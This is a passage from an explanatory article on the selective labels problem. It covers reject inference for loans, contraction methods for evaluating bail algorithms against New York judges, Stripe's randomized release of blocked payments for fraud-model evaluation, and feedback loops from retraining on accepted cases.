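The second figure looks too high. It is 7.8% of a $375 loan, but in the same analysis the largest gain from Bayesian evaluation at any loss rate tested was 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21. The largest gain from BASL was 2.07 cents. Depending on which pair of figures is right, the better check is worth between three and ten times as much as the better scorecard. The gain also depends on how much the lender recovers from defaulters. If it recovers more than 70% of what they owe, every method of checking leads it to accept as many people as possible, and if it recovers almost nothing, they all lead it to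 accept the minimum, so the choice of method makes no difference in either case.

Both methods helped more when the researchers used more characteristics. With about 2,100 to 2,400 characteristics, Bayesian evaluation cut the error in the estimated bad rate from as much as 0.069 to 0.002. With only seven, the gains were modest, and many banks still use scorecards that short. Both methods also require a lender to keep the files of people it turned down, which Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge raises privacy and consumer protection questions.

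### When the Heckman model wins

Heckman-type models correct for hidden selection, so Monedo, which automated its approvals, was an unfavourable test for them. Another reason the bivariate probit did badly there is that it is a simple linear model and coped poorly with so many characteristics. A two-step version, which first estimates the chance of acceptance and then feeds a correction term into a gradient boosting model, raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.803, although it breaks the method's assumption of normally distributed errors.

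To test when hidden selection matters, Kozodoi and colleagues simulated applicants with three characteristics and let the scorecard use only two. In each round they overruled a share of the scorecard's decisions based on the third, as a loan officer with private information might. With no overrides, the Heckman model did very badly, which they attribute to the close link between acceptance and default when a lender follows an accurate scorecard. The model improved as the share of overrides rose, and it beat BASL once overrides exceeded 20% of applications. In their discussion they put the threshold at 25% and describe the advantage as small.

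The lender with 1,000 applicants overruled its scorecard 200 times, refusing 50 people in the high band and accepting 150 in the low band, which is right at the lower threshold. Kozodoi and colleagues consider this much overriding implausible for lenders that rely heavily on data, but possible at some banks. They still recommend BASL as the safer default because it beat the plain scorecard at every level of overriding, whereas the Heckman model can be much worse than making no correction if the lender followed its score.

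Bayesian evaluation became less accurate as overrides increased, because its prior came from a scorecard that could not use the third characteristic. It was still much more accurate than a check on accepted applicants. The doubly robust estimate of the bad rate was still off by more than ten percentage points on average.

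## New York bail decisions and judges who disagree

If a judge jails a defendant before trial and an algorithm would have released him, nobody can find out whether the algorithm would have been right, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, named this problem, using bail as its example. It also proposed a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human judges without guessing how the people in jail would have behaved. Contraction requires several people to decide similar cases, some more leniently than others, and Monedo's automated approvals did not meet that condition.

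### The New York data

Judges in New York City decide on release by predicting whether the defendant will fail to appear in court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call this task intrinsically challenging even for experienced judges. State law required judges to consider only this risk, not the danger of new crimes. Hearings often last a few minutes.

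In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Their main analysis covers 554,689 cases. Judges released about 74% of the defendants and kept the other 146,000 or so in jail. About 15% of those released missed a court date.

The researchers trained a gradient boosting model on released defendants to predict who would miss court. The model used only facts available to the judge at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, and age was the only demographic characteristic. They then tested it on cases held out of training.

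Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. Releasing them may have been a serious error, but their outcomes don't show what judges should have done with the other half. Perhaps the judges noticed something about those defendants and kept the worst risks in jail, which would leave outcomes missing not at random.

Defendants in New York go before whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week see a similar mix of defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues ranked the judges within each of these groups by the share of defendants they released. The most lenient fifth released about 83% and the strictest fifth about 61%. Since their caseloads were alike, most of this gap must come from differences between the judges.

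### Contraction step by step

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, assigned at random. Judge A is lenient and detains 100 defendants, while Judge B is strict and detains 250. The analyst wants to know whether an algorithm that also detained 250 people would choose them better than Judge B did.

She starts with the 900 defendants whom Judge A released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. Of these, 135 missed court. The algorithm ranks the 900 by forecast risk. Judge A's 100 detained defendants stay in jail, and the analyst adds people from the top of the ranking until the total reaches 250. If N is the number of cases, R the number the lenient judge released and r the release rate to match, she adds

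(1 − r)N − (N − R)

people, which here is 250 − 100, or 150. She then counts the missed court dates among the 750 who are left and compares them with Judge B's.

| | Detained | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Judge A, plus the algorithm's 50 riskiest | 150 | 850 | 109 |
| Judge A, plus the algorithm's 100 riskiest | 200 | 800 | 90 |
| Judge A, plus the algorithm's 150 riskiest | 250 | 750 | 75 |
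| Judge B | 250 | 750 | 90 |

If the algorithm jails 250 people, the same number as Judge B, its decisions lead to 75 missed court dates, compared with 90 for Judge B. It could also jail only 200 people and match Judge B's 90 missed court dates.

Every number in the last column comes from people whom a judge released. The analyst doesn't need outcomes for the 100 defendants Judge A detained, because the algorithm never releases any of them. She also doesn't need outcomes for the 250 defendants Judge B detained, because she compares only the results of each policy's releases. She can compare one judge's 1,000 cases with the other's because cases are randomly assigned.

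She can also work out how many more reliable people each policy jails than Judge A does. Judge B detained 150 more people than Judge A and had 45 fewer missed court dates. With equivalent caseloads, Judge B therefore jailed 105 more people who would have turned up. The 150 people the algorithm added included 60 who missed court and 90 who did not.

A gap of 15 missed court dates between two groups of 1,000 could easily be chance, so the method requires many cases. New York had enough cases, and Kleinberg and colleagues grouped the judges into fifths instead of comparing individual judges.

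### The estimated gains

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth, and their missed-appearance rate was 9.9% lower. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, chosen from the defendants the most lenient judges released. Jailing 6.6 points more would have lowered the rate by 20.1%. The strictest fifth jailed 22.3 points more than the most lenient fifth, and their missed-appearance rate was 30.7% lower. The algorithm could have matched that reduction by jailing 11.2 points more.

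The paper is better known for two larger claims, which come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and decides every case. At the judges' release rate, the algorithm would have reduced what the researchers call crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%. If it had instead kept crime at the judges' level, it would have reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9%, from about 26% of defendants to about 15%.

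Unlike the contraction results, these figures depend on estimated outcomes. An algorithm that decides on everyone will release some people whom the judges jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. The gains are overstated if judges jailed people for good reasons that aren't in the file. The algorithm also beat the judges under contraction, which makes the simulation more believable but doesn't confirm the 24.7%.

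### Facts that the judge sees and the file lacks

A judge can see whether a defendant's family came to the hearing, or hear his lawyer explain why he missed an earlier court date, but Kleinberg and colleagues had no record of such things.

Contraction largely deals with this gap. If Judge B makes good use of what she sees in court, fewer of the people she releases miss their court dates, and the algorithm has to beat that result. In New York it did, so whatever the stricter judges knew was not enough to make up for their errors in weighing the recorded facts. The researchers also fitted a model to the judges' release decisions, and a rule based on that model did better than the judges themselves. They took this as a sign that the unrecorded part of a judge's decision is more often noise than insight.

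*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies bail judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a preference for releasing more people does not count against a judge. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better and seemed to make more use of relevant private information. Removing all discretion would prevent the other judges' mistakes, but it would also stop these judges from using what they know.

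Private information also affects contraction through the lenient judge, because Judge A's 100 detentions count towards the algorithm's result. If he is unusually good at spotting people who will abscond, the algorithm looks better than it is, and if he is unusually bad, it looks worse.

*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, a paper on studies that use random assignment to judges, gives an example in which three judges each decide whether 1,000 people are liable for negligence, 600 of whom were negligent. The strictest judge finds 590 people liable, including 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful. The most lenient finds 510 liable, including 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful. The stricter judges in this example are also more accurate, but an analyst who sees only how often each judge finds people liable cannot know that.

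Suppose these were bail decisions, and the 600 were people who would miss court. The strictest judge would release 410 people, 30 of whom would miss court. The most lenient would release 490, of whom 270 would miss court. If contraction started from the lenient judge's releases, even a perfect algorithm could detain only 80 more people before it matched the strict judge's 410 releases. That would leave 190 people who miss court, compared with the strict judge's 30. If the perfect algorithm decided all 1,000 cases itself and detained 590 people, as the strict judge did, only 10 of those it released would miss court. Contraction does worse because the lenient judge detained 180 people who would have appeared, and the algorithm can't release them.

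### What else judges may care about

An algorithm can predict missed court dates better than judges and still make worse decisions if the judges had other goals. They might have been most worried about violent crime, or wanted to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they could measure. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced all categories of crime, including violent crime, and could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. This makes it unlikely that the judges had accepted more missed court dates in exchange for fewer violent crimes. These checks don't cover aims that the data don't record. For example, a judge may release a mother of young children despite a high risk of a missed date because jail would do her family more harm, and the analysis would count that as a mistake. Matching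 release rates doesn't solve this problem, because judges who jail the same number of people may still disagree about whom jail would harm least.

Ashesh Rambachan developed a test for errors that neither a judge's private information nor a general preference for leniency can explain. The reasoning is simplest with one judge and two kinds of defendant. Suppose Judge C releases half of the older defendants with clean records, and 5% of those released miss court. A more lenient judge with an equivalent caseload releases 90% of such defendants, and 5% of those released miss court. If all defendants of this kind were released, at least 4.5% would miss court, and at most 14.5% would, if everyone in the 10% the lenient judge detained missed court. The defendants Judge C released account for 2.5 percentage points of that maximum, which leaves 12 points for the half she detained. At most 24% of the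 defendants she detained would therefore have missed court.

Meanwhile, she releases some young defendants with bad records, and 45% of them miss court. If she judged risk accurately and detained only people above some risk threshold, the people she detains would be riskier on average than the people she releases. They aren't, whatever she noticed in the courtroom. So she must be misjudging risk, unless she minds a missed court date more when the defendant is older, which the analyst has to rule out by assumption.

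Rambachan estimated in a *Quarterly Journal of Economics* paper that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes of this kind, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher because a judge whose choices pass the test may still be making mistakes that the bounds are too wide to expose.

### Working only from the lenient end

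Contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter. Judge A released 90% of defendants, so his cases lack the outcomes needed to evaluate an algorithm that would have released 95%.

The same limit applies to the example. Working alone, the algorithm might detain only 60 of the 100 people Judge A jailed and pick 40 others from the 750 still free. If 10 of those 40 had missed court, the algorithm would have 65 missed dates among people whose outcomes are known, plus between 0 and 40 among the people Judge A jailed but it would release. Its total would be between 65 and 105, a range that includes Judge B's 90. Contraction shows that Judge A and the algorithm together beat Judge B, but not whether the algorithm alone would. This matters less the more people Judge A releases.

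Lenient judges also narrow the worst-case bounds for the whole population. From Judge B's cases alone, the analyst can conclude only that between 9% and 34% of all defendants would miss court if released. Judge A's cases put the share between 13.5% and 23.5%. Both judges see the same population, so the analyst can use the narrower range for everyone.

Some analysts also extrapolate from the pattern across judges. Missed dates rise from 9% to 13.5% of cases as the release rate rises from 75% to 90%, and a straight line through these points gives 16.5% at a release rate of 100%. That is a reasonable guess if judges differ only in strictness. If they also differ in accuracy, the extrapolation can be wrong even when the line fits exactly. The three negligence judges, recast as bail judges, release 41%, 46% and 49% of their cases, and defendants miss court dates in 3%, 18% and 27% of all their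 cases. These points lie exactly on a straight line, which reaches 180% when everyone is released, although the true figure is 60%. Less extreme differences in strictness and accuracy could give a wrong answer that looks sensible.

### Accuracy and fairness with no assumption about the judges

A court choosing an algorithm usually wants it to be accurate for each racial group and to treat the groups alike, but it may have to give up some accuracy for more equal treatment, or the reverse. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a working paper from June that they revised in October, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study what can be learned about this trade-off from selectively observed outcomes. They describe each algorithm by its average error for each of two groups and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. One algorithm dominates another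 if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of results for algorithms that are not dominated by any other algorithm using the same information.

If outcomes are missing at random and there is enough overlap, the data determine the frontier between accuracy and fairness, and the paper provides an estimator based on inverse propensity weighting. Without any assumption about how judges chose, each possible set of missing outcomes gives its own frontier. The paper handles this case for one pair of measures, the share of wrong decisions for accuracy and the gap in decision rates between groups for fairness. With this pair, missing outcomes affect only the accuracy measure, because the rate at which an algorithm detains each group doesn't depend on outcomes.

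An existing algorithm can then be inefficient whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose it detains all 200 defendants of a certain kind. Past judges released 180 of them, and 170 of those came to court. The algorithm is wrong about at least 170 of the 200, even if the 20 whom judges detained would all have missed court. An algorithm that released all 200 would be wrong about at most 30. If this kind of defendant is equally common in both groups, releasing them leaves the gap in detention rates unchanged and reduces the errors in both. Judges may have detained the 20 because of information the algorithm lacks, but 20 outcomes are too few to change this result.

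For such cases the authors construct a single replacement that is better for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This is useful in legal disputes over discrimination, which can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Their result is more cautious than contraction because it does not use differences in leniency between judges, and it will often be inconclusive where judges detained a large share of people. The paper is still marked as preliminary, and the authors have not yet published the software or the applications to real data.

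### Randomising the advice

An analyst can learn from varied decisions even if judges don't naturally disagree. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) comments on work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who applied their methods to a trial that randomized whether the judge saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendation.

Randomly choosing which cases a judge decides with the tool's advice solves part of the problem. Suppose he hears 1,000 cases without the tool and releases 700 people, of whom 600 come to court and 100 don't. In another 1,000 cases with the tool, he releases 720, of whom 630 come and 90 don't. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have come to court if everyone had been released, but random assignment makes the number about the same for both. With the tool, he released 30 more people who came to court, so he wrongly jailed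 about 30 fewer, and he also wrongly released 10 fewer.

In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The subtraction works for comparing the judge with and without advice because he made real decisions in both sets of cases. It cannot fully evaluate the tool acting alone, because the tool would release some people whom the judge jailed with or without its advice. For those people, the researchers could give only a range.

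### When everyone decides alike

Contraction works only if judges disagree. If every judge in New York had released the same 74% of defendants, the method would have had no lenient judge to start from or stricter judge to compare against.

Judges who differ overall may still agree about some kinds of defendant. If every judge detains everyone accused of a particular offence, overlap fails for that offence, and randomly assigning cases to judges won't reveal what those defendants would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, proposes using such agreement to fill in missing labels. Where experts consistently make the same decision and the analyst believes this reflects expertise, she can add those cases to the data with the label the decision implies. If she isn't sure, she can use the added labels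 to check how a model treats such cases. This resembles labelling rejected applicants as bad, but only those every officer would have rejected. It has a similar weakness, since judges may agree consistently because they share a prejudice.

Risk tools may further reduce disagreement among judges. More than 60% of Americans live in places where judges consult one, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of predictive systems in public institutions. Some variation will remain as long as judges can overrule the tool, but the more closely they follow it, the fewer cases there will be in which one judge releases a person whom another would have jailed.

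A single model deciding every case would remove the variation between judges. If New York replaced its judges with a model that detained the riskiest 25% of defendants, analysts could still use the records of the other 75% to test whether a second model would choose better whom else to detain. They could not test whether the first model was right about the people it jailed, because no one like them would have been released. The worst-case range for the share of defendants who would miss court would be 25 percentage points wide, compared with 10 points when Judge A was hearing cases.

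## Payments that Stripe blocked, and the price of letting some through

A firm whose model decides every case can still create variation through *deliberate acceptance*. The firm lets through a few cases that the model would stop, chosen at random with a known probability, and observes their outcomes. Engineers at Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, have publicly described how they did this.

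### A new model that did worse than the old one

When a thief orders goods online with a stolen card number and the cardholder disputes the charge, the card processor takes the money back from the business that made the sale. Stripe's fraud product, Radar, scores each payment for risk and blocks those with high scores. Nobody disputes a blocked payment, because no money moved, so Stripe never finds out whether it was fraud.

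In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, describes how this caused trouble. Stripe trained a model on payments from January to September, checked it on October's payments, and blocked every payment that scored above 50. It left out November and December because disputes take time to arrive. A year later, it repeated the process with the same algorithm and the same kinds of data. The second model did much worse on its October check, and according to Manapat's slides, spot checks and customers' complaints suggested that it did even worse in use.

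Manapat did not think changes in fraudsters' methods could explain such a large drop. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the second was trained on records from which most of that fraud was missing. In an abstract for a 2015 version of the talk, Manapat had warned that a new model would be biased towards the "residual fraud", the kinds that its predecessor let through. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another Stripe talk from 2018, Senthil Nathan said that new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that the old one caught. Once the new model replaced the old one, that fraud could get through again.

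### Letting 5% through

Stripe's first fix was to let through a random 5% of the charges that scored above 50. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million charges.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate, among those let through | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent, among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
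| Estimated fraud among all charges in the column | 10,000 | 80,000 |

*Precision* is the share of charges marked for blocking that are fraud. Of the 5,000 such charges that Stripe let through, 4,000 were fraud, so precision is 80%. *Recall* is the share of all fraud that the model marks for blocking. To calculate it, the analyst has to estimate how many of the 100,000 high-scoring charges were fraud. Each had a 1 in 20 chance of being let through, so each one that passed represents 20 charges, and the 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. Adding the 10,000 low-scoring frauds gives 90,000, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

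This is inverse propensity weighting again, but Stripe knows the probabilities because it set them, whereas a bank reweighting its borrowers has to estimate them. Stripe used a random number to decide which high-scoring charges to let through, so their outcomes are missing at random by construction.

The weights also correct the training data. Without the 5% that Stripe lets through, the next model would be trained on 10,000 frauds in 900,000 charges, a fraud rate of 1.1% instead of 9%, and the old model would have scored every one of those frauds as safe. Stripe instead trains on all the charges that went through, with a weight of 20 for those that would normally have been blocked and 1 for the rest. It weights the validation data the same way.

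### Spending the losses where the answer is in doubt

The 5% rule treats a charge that scores 51 the same as one that scores 100. If the model is accurate, the charge that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through loses money and teaches the firm little. Stripe therefore lowered the chance of letting a charge through as its score rose, from fairly high just above 50 to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. Manapat compares this to a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud losses a month and wants to learn as much as possible from them.

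For charges of the same value, each dollar lost to fraud resolves more uncertainty when the chance of fraud is lower. Suppose a charge of value v has a chance f of being fraud. Letting it through costs fv on average, and the uncertainty of the outcome, measured by its variance, is f(1 − f). Dividing the variance by the average loss gives the uncertainty resolved per dollar, (1 − f) / v. For a $100 charge, this is 0.005 if the chance of fraud is 50% and 0.0002 if it is 98%, so each dollar lost on the first charge resolves 25 times as much uncertainty.

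Each charge then has its own weight, one divided by its chance of passing. Manapat works through six charges.

| Charge | Score | Chance of passing | Result | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Passed | Legitimate | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | Passed | Fraud | 1 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.30 | Blocked | Unknown | none |
| 4 | 65 | 0.20 | Passed | Fraud | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.0005 | Blocked | Unknown | none |
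| 6 | 60 | 0.25 | Passed | Legitimate | 4 |

Under the rule of blocking above 50, charges 4 and 6 have a combined weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. The total weight of fraud is 6, and the rule catches 5 of it, so recall is 83%. Stripe can use the same records to evaluate rules it never used. Blocking above 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall, and blocking above 62 would give 100% precision and 83% recall. Four outcomes are too few to show anything about real payments, but the method is the same with millions. An ordinary A/B test compares only the two models that receive traffic, whereas this method lets Stripe test any number of candidate models on one set of records.

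The falling curve makes the estimated total of fraud less precise when the analyst simply adds up weights. Suppose there are 10,000 frauds with scores near 50 and 10,000 with scores near 100. Allowing 5% of each group lets through 1,000 frauds, and the standard error of the estimated total is about 600. Allowing 9.9% of the first group and 0.1% of the second also lets through 1,000 frauds, but the standard error is about 3,200, because the estimate for the second group depends on about ten charges with a weight of 1,000 each. Stripe had this problem when it tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, and the numbers jumped whenever a single very heavily weighted charge entered or left the window. The 25-fold saving still holds for learning where the cut-off should be, or for an analyst who uses the score as a forecast and the passed charges to correct it. For a plain count of all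 fraud, a flatter curve is better, and Manapat says that Stripe's real curve was much flatter than the one on his slide.

A steep curve also makes some mistakes slow to find. If the model wrongly gives a score of 100 to 5,000 honest payments a month, and Stripe lets through one in 10,000 payments with that score, it will see the outcome of one of those honest payments about every two months.

The method also needs payments to be independent, but they often aren't, because a thief whose card fails will try again. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of being allowed, ten attempts would give him a 40% chance of getting through at least once. Manapat addresses this by making one random draw for the whole checkout session and allowing or blocking every attempt in it.

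The cost depends mostly on how precisely the firm wants to estimate recall. If the average fraud is $100, the 4,000 frauds in the first example cost $400,000. A $10,000 budget would cover 100 frauds, so the firm could let through about one in 800 high-scoring charges and still estimate recall to within about two percentage points. Under the usual card rules, the business that made the sale bears the loss, so a payment company running this test either spends its customers' money or has to reimburse them.

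### What payment companies report now

According to Stripe's documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar still blocks high-risk payments by default. In 2026, Bakouch announced in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that it now does so across all the payment methods it supports. Each extension adds more blocked payments, whose outcomes nobody will see.

Stripe also publishes results that depend on those outcomes. Stripe's *How we built it* puts wrongly blocked payments at 0.1% of legitimate ones and fraud at about one payment in 1,000. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked by mistake, so even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. Yet Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* claims $110 billion in blocked fraud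 for 2025, against $1.9 trillion in annual payment volume, or nearly 6% by value. The two fraud figures must count different things. One payment in 1,000 may be the fraud that remains after blocking, and the $110 billion may count one thief's repeated attempts many times. If the $110 billion is the value of everything that Radar blocked, it also counts legitimate payments blocked by mistake as prevented fraud.

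Researchers have also looked for evidence that doesn't require letting fraud through. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), a language model agent revises fraud rules and decides which blocked payments to release by looking at payments in the next risk band down, which went through and have known outcomes. In a replay where the true outcomes of blocked payments were also available, the agent chose the same family of payments to release with either source of evidence. It chose a slightly wider band when using the lower-risk payments, as one would expect if those payments were safer. Compared with a fixed model, recall rose by 12.3 points using the lower-risk payments and 15.0 using the true outcomes. The method extrapolates only from one risk band to the next, and the paper does not claim that it identifies the outcome of any single blocked payment.

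*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning in E-Commerce Payment Fraud* (2026) relies even less on observed outcomes. It trains a payment-blocking model with rewards calculated by code that a language model writes. For blocked payments, the language model used four of the 14 available signals and relied on two, with the newest fraud model's score as its only measure of confidence. The system had better precision by value than a baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons over four months. But if the newest fraud model is confidently wrong about some kind of payment, a reward based on its score will train the blocking model to make the same mistake.

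### Forty loans at random

The lender with 1,000 applicants could do what Stripe did. Suppose it draws 40 of its 400 rejected applicants at random, lends to them, and sees 10 default. The bad rate in the sample is 25%, with a conventional 95% range (1.96 standard errors either side) of about 12% to 38%.

Each of the 40 had a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn, so each counts as 10 people, and the estimate is 100 defaults among the 400. Adding the 48 defaults among accepted applicants gives 148, or 14.8% of all applicants. The range for this figure is about 9% to 20%, compared with worst-case bounds of 4.8% to 44.8%.

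The 40 loans rule out the extreme methods of reject inference, which assume that all the rejected applicants would have defaulted or that none would. They leave open the more plausible methods, including extrapolation, which put the rejected applicants' bad rate at 18%, and parcelling with a factor of 1.5, which put it at 27%. The sample implies a factor of about 1.4 but is consistent with anything from 0.6 to 2.1. Still, the analyst now has some evidence about the factor and doesn't have to make it up.

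The lender would need about 290 random loans to narrow the range to five points either side. That number barely changes with the size of the lender, so a bank that rejects 400,000 people a year would need to lend to fewer than one in a thousand of them. Additional random loans keep narrowing the range, unlike additional ordinary repayment records.

The lender also chooses how large its weights are. Here no borrower represents more than ten applicants, whereas at the German bank one borrower would have had to represent 307 because the bank accepted so few newcomers. Monedo's 1,967 unscored loans, which Kozodoi and colleagues used as a test set, came from a larger version of the same experiment.

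### Retraining on the survivors

A lender that never does this and retrains its scorecard every year may be misled by its own checks. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, simulated such a lender on three sets of real credit records, from card customers in Taiwan, the Chinese lending platform PPDai and LendingClub. They report that accuracy improved over the cycles while recall collapsed, so the model appeared to improve while getting worse at screening out defaulters.

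An earlier paper, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), explains how the simulation works. The lender starts with a random sample of customers whose outcomes it knows. For the Taiwanese records, this was 6,000 or 10,000 of the 30,000, depending on the model. In each later cycle, a new random sample of customers applies for loans. The lender accepts those the current model predicts will repay, sees only their outcomes, and retrains the model on everyone it has accepted so far.

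Scarone (2026) summarizes his doctoral work in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* and gives figures for the Taiwanese data after ten cycles. The useful figure is the share of defaulters in the training data, which should stay near the 22.0% found among all customers.

| How the lender treats rejected applicants | Defaulters in the training data |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 17.1% |
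| Labels them with the model's own forecasts | 26.8% |
| True rate among all customers | 22.0% |

The first error arises because the lender lends only to people who look safe. The second arises in the method Scarone calls simple extrapolation, which labels rejected applicants with the model's forecasts. If the lender rejects exactly those whom the model expects to default, this method marks nearly all of them bad. Fuzzy augmentation and Crédit Agricole's "twins" method kept the share marked bad close to the true rate.

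Accuracy was a misleading way to compare the seven strategies. Labelling rejected applicants with forecasts gave the highest accuracy in all six combinations of data and model, while a strategy that used every applicant's true outcome was less accurate than ignoring the rejected applicants. Scarone's explanation is that a full mix of outcomes is harder to learn, which makes most sense if each model is checked on the kind of records it was trained on, as a lender would do. On the Taiwanese data, a model that approved everyone would also be right 78% of the time without identifying any defaulters.

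The accounts differ on recall. In Scarone's summary, labelling with forecasts has the highest recall and accuracy, while the 2025 paper reports that accuracy fell slightly and recall and precision improved. Some of the difference may come from whether recall counts defaulters or good payers. The training default rate is a safer guide because it doesn't depend on that choice.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates break the loop by approving a fraction r of the applicants whom the model would reject. The lender sees none of these applicants' repayment outcomes when r is 0 and all of them when r is 1. On the Taiwanese data, raising r from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by only 1.5% and raised *kickout* by 16%. Their kickout, which differs from the measure of the same name used to test CI-EX, is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid. For the lender with 1,000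 applicants, the 40 loans give an estimated kickout of 25% minus 75%, or −0.5. A negative kickout doesn't necessarily mean that the lender is choosing badly, since a bank that loses money once 10% of borrowers default is right to refuse a group in which 25% would.

They also found that an r of 2% to 5% was enough to show how bad the loop had become, with almost no loss of accuracy. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the lender. For 400 rejected applicants, 5% is 20 loans, and if 5 defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate would be 6% to 44%. As in the Crédit Agricole simulations, all three data sets cover only people who had already obtained credit.

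*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) reports a similar result with simulated data, where every outcome is known. After repeated retraining, the model's AUC was 0.795 on the people it had accepted and 0.671 on everyone. Approving some rejected people at random raised the AUC on everyone to 0.738, compared with 0.777 when no outcomes were hidden. One group, 15% of the population, had a characteristic that made good outcomes more likely. The model accepted none of them without random approvals, 14.6% with random approvals, and 58.6% when no outcomes were hidden. Random approvals therefore closed most of the gap in AUC but only about a quarter of the gap in acceptance.

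### Who pays for the forty loans

The lender's own loss may be small. On the Monedo researchers' assumed figures for payday loans, a good loan earns about $65 and a bad one loses about $155, so 30 good loans and 10 bad ones would make a profit of $400. The experiment would then have shown that the cut-off was too strict. A bank that earns $500 on a good $10,000 loan and loses $5,000 on a bad one would lose $35,000 on the same 40 loans, and about $250,000 on the 290 loans it needs for a narrower range. The bank would get only one estimate for that money, but the estimate would affect every later decision about the cut-off.

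A fraudulent payment that Stripe lets through costs a business some money. When a loan made to gather data fails, it can also harm the borrower, who may face debt collection and a damaged credit record. *Reject inference methods in credit modeling*, a guide from the consultancy RiskSpan, dismisses accepting everyone as impractical because it would involve "some degree of irresponsible lending". That objection is strongest for the applicants with the lowest scores and weaker for those just under the cut-off. Rejection can harm applicants too. If the 25% default rate is right, about 300 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, and nobody would know that without the experiment.

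*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how often a lender overrides its model and how far below the cut-off it lends. This resembles Stripe's falling curve and protects the borrowers most likely to default. But a lender that never lends below some score learns nothing about the applicants there. The paper also notes that Black and Hispanic applicants in the US have historically had lower credit scores than white applicants. A minimum score would therefore exclude more of them from the experiment, and the lender would learn least about people whom earlier scorecards may have misjudged.

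Choosing approvals by a draw creates a legal difficulty for lenders that payments mostly avoid, because two people with identical files would get different answers. Regulation B prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, and a draw that gives every rejected applicant the same chance does not discriminate on those grounds. A lender that limits the draw to higher scores would have a harder case to make. According to a white paper from SAFE, a research institute in Frankfurt, applicants, regulators and courts have also traditionally insisted on an explanation of why a lender refused credit. The draw only adds approvals, so the other 360 people were still refused for their low scores, but some of them could reply that the lender gave a loan to someone with exactly the same score.

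But lenders already treat similar applicants unequally. In the low band, loan officers accepted 150 of 500 applicants for reasons that are not in the file, and no one can say what chance each applicant had. A lender that filled a few of those places by random draw would make less use of what its officers know about individual applicants, but it would know exactly what chance each person in the draw had.

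## Predictions that change what happens: credit inquiries and intensive care

Refused loans and blocked payments leave blanks in the records, but other predictions leave an outcome that they helped to produce.

Suppose hospital software flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would have done so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. Only 10 patients deteriorate, so 10% of the alerts appear correct, although 40% were. Now suppose a model labels 100 unconscious patients as hopeless, and 20 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from all 100, and all die. All the model's predictions appear correct, although 20 were wrong.

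A prediction is *self-defeating* if it helps prevent the outcome it forecasts, as the alert's did, and *self-fulfilling* if it helps bring that outcome about, as the model's did. A hospital that judges the alert and the model by its records may switch off a useful alert and rely on a model that is causing deaths.

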